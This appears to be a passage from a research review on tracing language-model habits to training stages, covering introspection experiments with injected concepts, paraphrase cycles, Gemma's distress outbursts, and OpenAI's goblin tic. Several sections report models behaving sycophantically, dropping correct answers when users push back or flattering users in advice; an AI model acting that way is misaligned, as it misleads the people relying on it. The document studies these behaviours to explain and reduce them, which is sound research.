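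The results for Claude Opus 4 also cast doubt on the judge. It counted all 50 answers the model gave without a first prompt as reports of experience, but the sample answers from that condition express uncertainty, and one begins by saying the model "cannot identify a clear subjective experience". Either the samples are unrepresentative or the judge counted expressions of doubt as reports of experience.

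Kaiser and Enderby raise a different objection, that the "deception" features may track compliance with post-training rather than deception. Turning them down would then give the model a new belief about itself instead of revealing a hidden one. Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it took a statement to be true, and found no clear sign that models were lying when they denied being conscious. However, they did not use a self-referential prompt, and accept that such a prompt might create a state their questions missed. Berg and colleagues answer the compliance objection by pointing out that the same steering did not make Llama more willing to write violent, sexual or other discouraged content.

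*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that models may be drawing on the many descriptions of inner life that people have written, without representing this as a performance. The role-play features would then play no part in producing the reports. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would also explain why three companies' models respond alike, since they all learned from such writing.

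Developers' current practices probably affect how claims of consciousness vary with model size. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the major AI companies have quietly agreed that models should deny being conscious. In Perez and colleagues' 2022 study, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models, both base and fine-tuned, agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" with a consistency of 90% to 95%. In Kaiser and Enderby's tests, larger Qwen models denied being conscious more firmly than smaller ones. The two studies asked different questions of different models, but they make it unlikely that greater ability alone pushes models towards claiming experience.

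### Noticing an injected concept

Self-reports are easier to check when the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) arranged this by adding representations of chosen words to Claude models' activations. To represent "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, where the prompt explained that researchers might inject thoughts and asked the model whether it detected one.

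To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say that it noticed a thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injection also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

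Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable of the nine models in the study, which suggests that the ability grows with general capability, but Lindsey found no strong link between the two among the other seven. Post-training made a clear difference. None of the base models detected injected thoughts at a higher rate than they raised false alarms. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same base models but have post-training that discourages refusals. Some of these did better than the public versions, and others often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in the open model Qwen-32B and two larger models, and cites later work that also found the ability only after post-training.

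Lindsey's scoring could exaggerate the gap between Opus and the other models, because an answer had to meet all four conditions to count as a success. A model that met each condition 67% of the time, independently, would succeed in 20% of trials, while one that met each 40% of the time would succeed in fewer than 3%. Other tasks in the study ranked the models differently. When told to think about a word while copying out an unrelated sentence, every model represented the word more strongly than when told not to think about it, and the difference was typically larger in the less capable models. Lindsey acknowledges that the Claude models differ in too many ways to say what causes the differences in performance.

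Open models let researchers run the same test properly across a range of model sizes. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, first found that Lindsey's yes-or-no question does not work for small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to "Did you detect an injected thought?", but also to unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 settings, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. Anyone who compared this model's rate of "yes" answers with Claude's would have mistaken a general bias towards "yes" for an ability to detect injected thoughts.

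Hahami and colleagues therefore asked models which of several sentences had received the injection. A general bias towards "yes" cannot help with this. In a test with five sentences, where guessing gives 20%, the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters reached at most 20%, about 65% and about 88%. In a second test with ten sentences, the apparent threshold depends on the way of summarising the results:

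| Untrained Llama model | Best setting | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 14.4% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 16.8% |

Under the best settings, the ability seems to appear abruptly between 1 and 3 billion parameters, while the averages rise gradually and stay close to the 10% expected from guessing. The two columns are compatible because the larger models can locate an injection under favourable conditions, but those conditions are rare.

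Training can also make up for size. Hahami and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on examples of the task, and its average rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, far above the 8-billion-parameter model without that training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns that such training may install a narrow skill instead of bringing out an ability the model already had. Either way, a small model's failure does not show that its size makes the task impossible. The paper also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can detect that something is unusual but often can't tell which concept it is, and fall back on guessing common words.

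The largest Gemma model in the same study has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design passes each token through only part of the network. An investigator ordering models by size could reasonably use either number.

### Repeated paraphrasing

A shared behaviour can also come from the structure of a task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. There are many ways to reword most sentences, but the models soon switched back and forth between two similar versions. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

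$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(T_1,T_3) + d(T_2,T_4) + \dots + d(T_{M-2},T_M)}{M-2}$$

*T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, *M* is the number of rounds, and *d* is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle gives *τ* = 1, but so does a text that has stopped changing, so telling them apart also requires comparing consecutive versions. Wang and colleagues found that consecutive versions differed more than versions two rounds apart.

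On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81, Llama 3 8B 0.72 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. The larger model cycled slightly less in both pairs, but Qwen2.5-72B had one of the strongest cycles, so there is no consistent trend with size. The cycle also persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B within the same series, which no single model's own training can easily explain.

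Randomly changing the wording of the request did not break the cycle, and raising the temperature weakened it only until the output became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered *τ* from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered *τ* from 0.77 to 0.73 when words were replaced with synonyms, and to 0.62 when words were swapped around.

In the most informative test, Wang and colleagues showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and required the new version to differ from both. The two-step cycle became a three-step cycle, as expected if the model simply returns to the most familiar wording the instructions allow. Tasks that can be undone, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, produced similar cycles. Translation is weak evidence, though, because switching between two languages is a two-step cycle by design.

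The sampling method also strengthened the cycle. In each round, the software generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Choosing one at random weakened the cycle. A chat app normally samples a single reply, so its users might see less of this behaviour than the experiment suggests.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

In an ordinary conversation, a model's own replies can make a behaviour more likely to return. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied this with false answers, refusals and sycophancy. They put questions on similar topics one after another to make conversations of 20 turns, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour. They then added two probabilities:

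$$S = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present before}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent before})$$

If earlier replies make no difference, the behaviour has the same probability *p* after any reply, so *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. A higher value means the conversation tends to stay in its current state. On one set of questions designed to provoke refusals, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, which gives *S* = 1.57.

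A high *S* could also come from neighbouring questions being alike. A model asked about two similar weapons will probably refuse both times, even if it ignores its first reply. *S* fell when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, but shuffling also makes neighbouring questions less alike, so the drop fits both explanations. Their better test kept the question the same and compared the model's replies to it after different earlier replies. They ran this test only on Llama 3.1 8B.

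| Behaviour and question set | *S*, average of three open models | *S* with the question held fixed, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The columns cover different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that most of the apparent persistence of refusals came from the questions being similar. Sycophancy towards a user who is wrong hardly changed, so the model's earlier replies probably do affect it.

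GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave values between 0.99 and 1.40 on the questions about facts and sycophancy. Models from four developers therefore show some persistence, although Opus 4.5 showed none when the user was wrong. In the open models, Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the average activations for replies with and without the behaviour. Behaviours with a larger angle persisted more (a correlation of 0.78 over 18 combinations of model and question set), and the team calls this a "geometric trap". But in the shuffled conversations the persistence mostly disappeared while the angles stayed much the same, so a large angle is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

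Persistence affects how investigators should compare rates. Suppose a model that has not just mentioned sleep does so in 2% of its replies, and that after one mention it has a 90% chance of mentioning sleep again in the next reply. In the long run, the share of replies that mention it is

$$\frac{P(\text{start})}{P(\text{start}) + P(\text{stop})} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.10} \approx 17\%$$

If the chance of another mention is 95%, the share rises to about 29%, even though the model is no more likely to bring up sleep in the first place. Two models could differ greatly in their overall rates because one stays on a subject longer. A test can separate these tendencies by reporting how often each model starts the habit and how often it continues it.

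### Changing the conversation

To find out whether the conversation's format produces a habit, an investigator can change one feature at a time.

A model's behaviour may depend on its conversation partner, so testers can have it talk to another company's model, a person or a fixed script. When two copies of a model drift into spiritual talk, for example, each copy's replies may encourage the other. If the drift stops when one copy is replaced with a different partner, it depends on the pairing. A fixed script gives every model the same user messages, but these soon stop fitting the model's replies, and the mismatch can itself cause odd behaviour.

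In most experiments the model writes the assistant's replies. The investigator can have it write the user's messages instead, or change which speaker begins. A habit that appears only in the assistant's replies probably depends on how developers train models to play the assistant.

Longer conversations give a habit more chances to appear. If a model has a 2% chance of starting to mention sleep in each reply, it will have done so in 33% of chats with 20 replies and 87% of chats with 100, even if length has no effect on that chance. To show that length matters, the investigator has to find that the chance per reply rises later in the chat. Filling the early part with unrelated material can then show whether the number of words alone raises the chance, or whether the model has to see its own earlier remarks.

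If chats that open with tax, football and programming all end with bedtime advice, the opening topic is not the cause. Shuffling topics within a chat instead tests whether the habit needs a coherent conversation to persist.

Whole conversations vary so much that these tests can require hundreds of them. Branching a single conversation is often more efficient. The investigator saves a chat just after the first bedtime remark, makes a copy that replaces the remark with a neutral one, and generates 100 continuations of each version. Because everything else is identical, a difference in later bedtime advice must come from the remark or from chance. Repeating this with several dozen chats shows whether the result holds beyond the first.

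**Architecture** is the hardest feature to change. Nearly all chat models are transformers, which look back at the earlier tokens each time they produce a new one. Mamba models instead carry forward a compressed summary of the text. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several passes. If a habit depends on writing one token after another, diffusion models should show it less. But existing Mamba and diffusion models also differ from the leading chat models in size, data and post-training, so a missing habit would have several possible explanations. A convincing test would compare two models of similar ability that have different architectures but the same training text and post-training.

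## Finding the training stage at which the behaviour appears

A model is easier to compare with its own earlier checkpoints than with a model of a different architecture, because checkpoints differ only in the training between them, while models with different architectures usually differ in many other ways too. Suppose a model never gave bedtime advice as a base model or after SFT, but gave it in 20% of long chats after DPO. The investigator could then stop searching the pre-training text and look at the preference pairs. If the base model already gave the advice and SFT made it rarer, the developer's example answers probably suppressed a tendency learned in pre-training.

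Only Anthropic can run this test on Claude, because it has not released Claude's base models or intermediate checkpoints. Few other developers release theirs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three model families with a public checkpoint after each stage. The pre-training text of Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, is not public, though. With many other open models, an investigator can only compare the base with the finished version, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) does for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. That comparison shows whether post-training changed a behaviour, but not which stage changed it.

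### Getting usable answers from a base model

A base model may follow a user's question with more questions, as if writing a quiz, so investigators usually give it a dialogue to continue, with the labels "User" and "Assistant". *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) did this without a system message or instructions, though its base models wrote the user's side of the conversation.

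Many of the replies are still unusable. Yang and colleagues discarded replies in which a model made up its own questions, which base models did especially often. Discarding replies can distort the comparison, because the remaining replies may be answers to the easier questions.

Base models also change their answers easily, which can look like sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured this at 741 training checkpoints of 30 open models. They used short moral stories, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again.

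At the end of its first stage of pre-training, OLMo 3 7B switched to the opposite verdict with an average probability of 46% after the neutral remark and about 70% after the user stated the opposite opinion, a difference of 24 points. Without the neutral remark as a control, the whole 70% would have looked like sycophancy, even though the model switched about two-thirds as often without any pressure.

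A base model may also have had some training as an assistant. Before releasing OLMo 3's base model, Ai2 put it through a "mid-training" phase that included instructions and answers. In the first 2,000 steps of that phase, the effect of the user's opinion rose from 24 to 59 points. Someone who tested only the released base model might wrongly conclude that it had learned to give in to users from ordinary writing.

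Recent web text also contains many conversations with chatbots, so a base model can pick up ChatGPT's or Claude's habits before its own developer begins post-training. Checkpoints from before mid-training avoid the first problem. Base models from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly avoid the second, but they are much less capable.

### Prefilling and its biases

Investigators can also compare a base model with a chat model by prefilling. They write the first words of the assistant's reply, and each model continues from there. This keeps the base model on the subject and gives every model the same starting point.

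An opening that stops after "You've been working on this for six hours" tests whether a model starts the behaviour, since the model may or may not bring up sleep. If the opening instead stops after "You really should get some", the model almost has to mention sleep, so this tests whether it continues the behaviour.

It also matters who wrote the opening. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions,

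$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own replies than on four other chat models' replies to the same prompts, while the base version showed no such difference. In OLMo 3 32B, the difference first appeared after SFT. An opening in one chat model's style may therefore affect that model differently from its rivals, and differently from its own base version.

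Chat models sometimes reject an opening. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote openings that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games when the model normally chose indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these openings as text it had not written, depending on the type of prefill, and never made that claim about its own text. It often went back to its usual answer without identifying the opening as foreign. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while unfamiliar preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. A model may therefore still return to its usual answer when the opening is rewritten in a neutral style.

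### Gemma's distress under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used prefilling in *Gemma Needs Help* to find out where the outbursts of despair in Google's models come from. They first measured the outbursts in nine models from seven families. Most of the tests used number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150. The prompt falsely stated that a solution existed, and the user rejected every answer. In other tests, the user rejected answers to ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, or to requests taken from real users.

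Each model gave 4,000 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative expression in each on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high distress. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs reached high distress, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Some of its replies were coherent apologies for "failing spectacularly", and others broke down into capital letters and rows of crying emojis.

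A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 responses, and its scores were within one point of the first judge's on 78% of them. Both judges belong to model families in the test, but a bias of a few points towards related models can't explain a gap between 70% and 1%. The scoring did produce some false alarms. For example, GPT-5.2's highest score on real users' requests was a 5, apparently because it wrote in a calculus answer that a radius would have to "expand violently".

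Soligo and colleagues then changed the conversation to see what set off the outbursts:

- **No rejection.** When the user said "Continue" or "Okay" instead, Gemma's average score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7. Being stuck for several turns was not enough.
- **Earlier replies hidden.** When a note replaced each of Gemma's earlier replies, about 14% of responses showed high distress by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the normal test. Gemma's own replies were therefore making its later ones worse.
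- **One long message.** When the whole conversation was inside a single user message, 77% of responses still reached high distress by the eighth turn, so the chat layout made little difference.

The behaviour is not quite unique to Google's models. In an earlier, informal test with a different judge, Microsoft's small Phi-4-multimodal model reached high distress in 20% of responses by the fifth turn, compared with 34% for Gemma. Phi's outbursts were mostly garbled, and Soligo and colleagues left the model out of the main study, but its result still weakens any explanation that depends on something only Google has.

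To compare base and chat models, Soligo and colleagues took 20 highly distressed responses from Gemma's chat version, half to puzzles and half to other questions. They cut the puzzle responses either 20 tokens in, while the text was still neutral, or where the first emotional words appeared. They cut the others only where the first emotional words appeared. They then used Claude to paraphrase the openings to remove Gemma's style. The base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

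The base models showed similar levels of distress. On puzzles, none had an average score above 1.5. On the other questions, averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and 14% of OLMo's continuations showed high distress, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. Post-training raised distress in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From a neutral opening on a puzzle, Gemma's chat version reached high distress in 6% of continuations, its base version in 2%, and the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo in 0%.

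The difference between 6% and 2% is less certain than the 500 continuations behind each rate would suggest, because they share only ten openings. If, for illustration, the correlation between continuations of the same opening were 0.1, the 500 would be worth about 85 independent samples, and the four-point gap would be only 1.3 standard errors. The stronger evidence is that average distress moved in the same direction in all three kinds of test, and that the finished models differ greatly when they write their own replies.

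Taking the openings from Gemma could also have biased the results. Claude paraphrased only the last reply, so the earlier ones stayed in Gemma's own words, which may have made Gemma's chat version more likely to continue in the same way. This bias can't explain the results of the rejection tests, which used no prefills. It should also matter less for the base models, if they respond to their own family's text as Llama's base model did. Repeating the tests with openings written by people, or by several models, would settle the question.

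The Qwen result has a separate weakness because it shows the effect of post-training on Qwen2.5, an earlier generation than the Qwen3 32B model used in the rejection tests. Soligo and colleagues used the older model for this comparison because Alibaba had not released the base version of Qwen3 32B.

Prefilling also tests only one reply at a time. In the full test, Gemma's distress built up over several turns, and nobody knows whether the three base models would still behave alike after seven rejections.

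### Removing the distress with 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues next tried to train the distress out of Gemma. To get calm answers, they added reassurance to the puzzles, such as telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, but 10.5% of its responses still showed high distress. They kept only the answers that scored 0 or 1 for distress, deleted the reassurance, and paired 280 calm answers with distressed answers to the same questions. One round of DPO on these pairs cut high-distress responses from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

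SFT on 650 calm answers failed to reduce Gemma's distress, and SFT on a second set, written in the style of an enthusiastic teacher, made it slightly worse. Soligo and colleagues suggest that SFT made the replies longer, which left more room for emotion. The calm answers may also not have been calm enough. One that scored 0 included the words "I feel terrible", and Gemma would have learned to imitate such phrases too.

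DPO prevented the spirals but did not train Gemma to recover from them. When Soligo and colleagues had the retrained model continue from the middle of an extreme outburst, 38% of its responses still showed high distress, about the same share as for the base model.

These results show that a small amount of preference training can remove the distress, but not what caused it. The cause could be Google's example answers, its preference data or its rewards. Google has not released the intermediate checkpoints that would narrow this down.

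### Detecting an injected concept

OLMo's checkpoints made a finer comparison possible for another behaviour, the ability to notice a concept that researchers have added to a model's activations, which Lindsey first reported in Claude. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied it in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts such as bread and justice. They used two rates:

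$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{model reports a thought} \mid \text{injection})$$

$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{model reports a thought} \mid \text{no injection})$$

TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. A model can detect injections only if TPR is higher than FPR.

Gemma's base model reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The chat version did so in 38% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Post-training therefore stopped the false reports without making Gemma report injected thoughts more often.

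The zero holds only for the prompts tested. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that the results depend heavily on the prompt, though some detection remained after their controls.

In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared at the DPO checkpoint. To find out why, Macar and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint in several ways, using 5,000 of OLMo's own preference pairs.

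| Model or training | TPR minus FPR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO on the 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| The same, starting from the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

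A negative value means the model reported thoughts more often without an injection than with one. DPO produced the ability, but SFT on the same preferred answers did not, so the ability seems to depend on the comparison between good and bad answers.

The subject of the training data mattered little. Macar and colleagues divided the training pairs into eight domains, including code, mathematics, safety and multilingual text. Removing any one domain left a difference of 8.3 to 14.2 points, and training on only one gave a difference of 3.8 to 14.9 points. If a few odd conversations about injected thoughts had caused the ability, removing the domain that contained them should have eliminated it.

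The data could still play a part. Shuffling the labels removed the ability, so DPO produces it only if the preferred answers differ consistently from the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that for almost half of OLMo 3's pairs, Ai2 took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. That contrast could run through every domain, so removing any one domain would leave it in place. But most developers train their models to prefer better answers to worse ones, so the results still fit a shared practice much better than something peculiar to one company's data.

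DPO alone does not account for Gemma's result, so something else in Google's post-training must contribute to it. The best version that Macar and colleagues trained from Gemma's base model reached 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's own chat version.

### How post-training hides the ability

Developers often train chat models to deny having thoughts, and this could hide an ability to detect injections. To test this, Macar and colleagues calculated the average difference between Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing, and removed that direction from the activations. At a weaker injection strength than before, the true positive rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false positive rate rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, and removing a random direction mostly had no such effect.

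In a second test, the researchers trained chat models to prefer answers that say they have something like internal states. This raised correct detections and kept false reports near zero. Training for an emotional style mainly increased false reports, and training for cautious wording had no effect. The models' denials that they have internal states therefore seem to be hiding their ability to make correct detections.

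They also trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations in every trial. It raised detection by about 75 points on concepts not used to train it, with no false reports. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because training the vector may have added a new skill.

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma arrives at its answer. They used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into simpler features. One group of features, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No" and is most active when no concept has been injected. A much larger group, the evidence carriers, responds to injected concepts and reduces the gates' activity. Once that activity is low enough, the model can report a thought. Some carriers are specific, such as geological ones for "granite", and others respond to many concepts.

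When Macar and colleagues injected a concept but held the main gates at their normal level, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they lowered the gates without injecting anything, Gemma reported a thought in up to 25% of trials. Turning off the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

This gate responded much less clearly to injections in the base model, which fits the finding that post-training produces the ability. The gate still worked with the refusal direction removed, so refusal probably hides the ability in some other way.

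A model can show the ability at an earlier training stage if the task is easier. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one had changed. The released base model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it at layer 6. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

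They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. It was right 98% of the time at a very early checkpoint, when the model's own answers were still at chance, and 37% of the time in an untrained network. The activations therefore contain the information long before the model can report it. Rubin and colleagues did not test yes-or-no detection, so their results are compatible with those of Macar and colleagues. DPO may teach a model when to say yes without giving it new information about its activations.

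### When different tests point to different stages

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. But when Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints on three sycophancy tests, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training, in all nine combinations of test and model family. In contrast, Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled at DPO, a form of preference training. The table shows both groups' results for OLMo 3 7B.

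| Test | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal (Yang) | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (Yang) | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal advice (Yang) | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Drops a correct multiple-choice answer when challenged (Blank) | Not tested | 12% | 32% | About the same |

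An investigator who asks when "sycophancy" appears needs to say which kind, because the largest increase comes at SFT for personal advice, at RL for opinions and at DPO for multiple-choice answers. The first and last rows seem to measure nearly the same thing, but the studies differ in method. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model initially answered correctly, and they challenged the answers with short replies such as "That's wrong!" Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that became more elaborate and eventually cited sources. The base model's 78% may also include some of the instability that Huang and Cai found with their neutral remark.

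Huang and Cai found that a shared tendency can differ in detail from model to model. Most of the 30 models showed some sycophancy before post-training, but which stories a finished model gave in on depended mostly on its own post-training. They predicted this pattern for Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for how the model behaved without pressure. Using its own DPO checkpoint as the predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another model from the same Llama base removed only 19%. Two companies' models could therefore be equally sycophantic overall but give in on different questions.

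### Why the stage is not yet the cause

Each training stage changes several things at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that comparing released checkpoints does not isolate the effect of one training method. If bedtime advice first appeared after DPO, the cause could be the method, the particular preference pairs, or a tendency from SFT that DPO only strengthened.

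Later training stages often strengthen or weaken behaviours a model has already learned. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed habits that Tülu 3 had learned in SFT and found that DPO and RL strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but rarely removed them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted such changes more successfully from how common a behaviour was after SFT and how much reward replies containing it earned compared with other replies. Behaviours that earned above-average reward became more common, and those that earned below-average reward became rarer.

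Testing too few chats at an early checkpoint can make a habit seem to begin later than it did. Suppose a model gives bedtime advice in 1% of long chats after SFT and in 30% after RL. A test of 100 long chats at the SFT checkpoint has a 37% chance of finding no instances, and the investigator would then attribute the habit to RL, though the model learned it from the example answers used in SFT.

To test a cause, researchers have to change one part of a stage and train again. Blank and colleagues did this with the Qwen answers in OLMo 3's preference data. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the preferred answers, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, which wrote the rejected answers. After training on these pairs, the model dropped 35% of its correct answers when challenged. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it dropped 0.6%, compared with 12% at the SFT checkpoint.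 Both runs used the same stage, method and prompts, so the difference came from which Qwen model's answers the training preferred.

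## Tracing the behaviour to data or rewards, and retraining to check

Blank and colleagues could test their explanation because they already suspected the Qwen answers and had OLMo 3's preference data. An investigator who knows only that bedtime advice first appeared during RL has to find the responsible reward or examples among thousands or millions of candidates. The search usually finds a correlation, such as a reward that tends to favour the habit, which the developer can test by retraining.

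### OpenAI's goblin investigation

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for such tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

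OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and that "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The launch may not have caused these increases, because users and their topics may also have changed. Counting the same words in users' messages would show whether ChatGPT was just following its users. Word counts also include ordinary uses. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same tic, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

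**Concentration in one personality.** The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and many of the mentions came from users who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio between the two rates is

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

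Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the difference is a correlation, and it can't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. Nerdy's system prompt asks for playful language and tells the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, and OpenAI accepts that this explains part of the habit. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk about fantasy games more often. Sending identical messages with and without the prompt would remove that difference between users.

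OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention changed the product but not the training. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two-thirds with no change to the model. The drop confirms where the goblins appeared but doesn't show how the model learned to mention them.

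OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during RL, comparing those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words did not affect the reward, that figure should be near 50%.

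OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 21 tosses about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the datasets were independent.

The comparison keeps the task the same, but the answers may differ in more than one word. An answer with a goblin in it may be funnier throughout, and the humour may have earned the higher score. An easy test would be to replace "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and score both versions. OpenAI reports no such test. The model could learn the habit whether the word or the humour raised the score, because RL makes everything in a high-scoring answer more common. But the best fix depends on which it was. If the reward gives higher scores to humour in general, penalising one word may just lead the model to mention another creature.

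OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet ChatGPT also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other conversations. That is plausible, but this evidence is also correlational, because another reward for lively writing could have raised both rates.

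**Reused answers.** Developers often use a model's own answers as SFT examples for later training. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It describes a loop in which a reward makes the tic more common, answers containing the tic become SFT data, and training on them makes it more common still. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy prompt can't be the direct cause of its tic. The loop would explain the increase, but finding the words in the data doesn't show how much those examples contributed.

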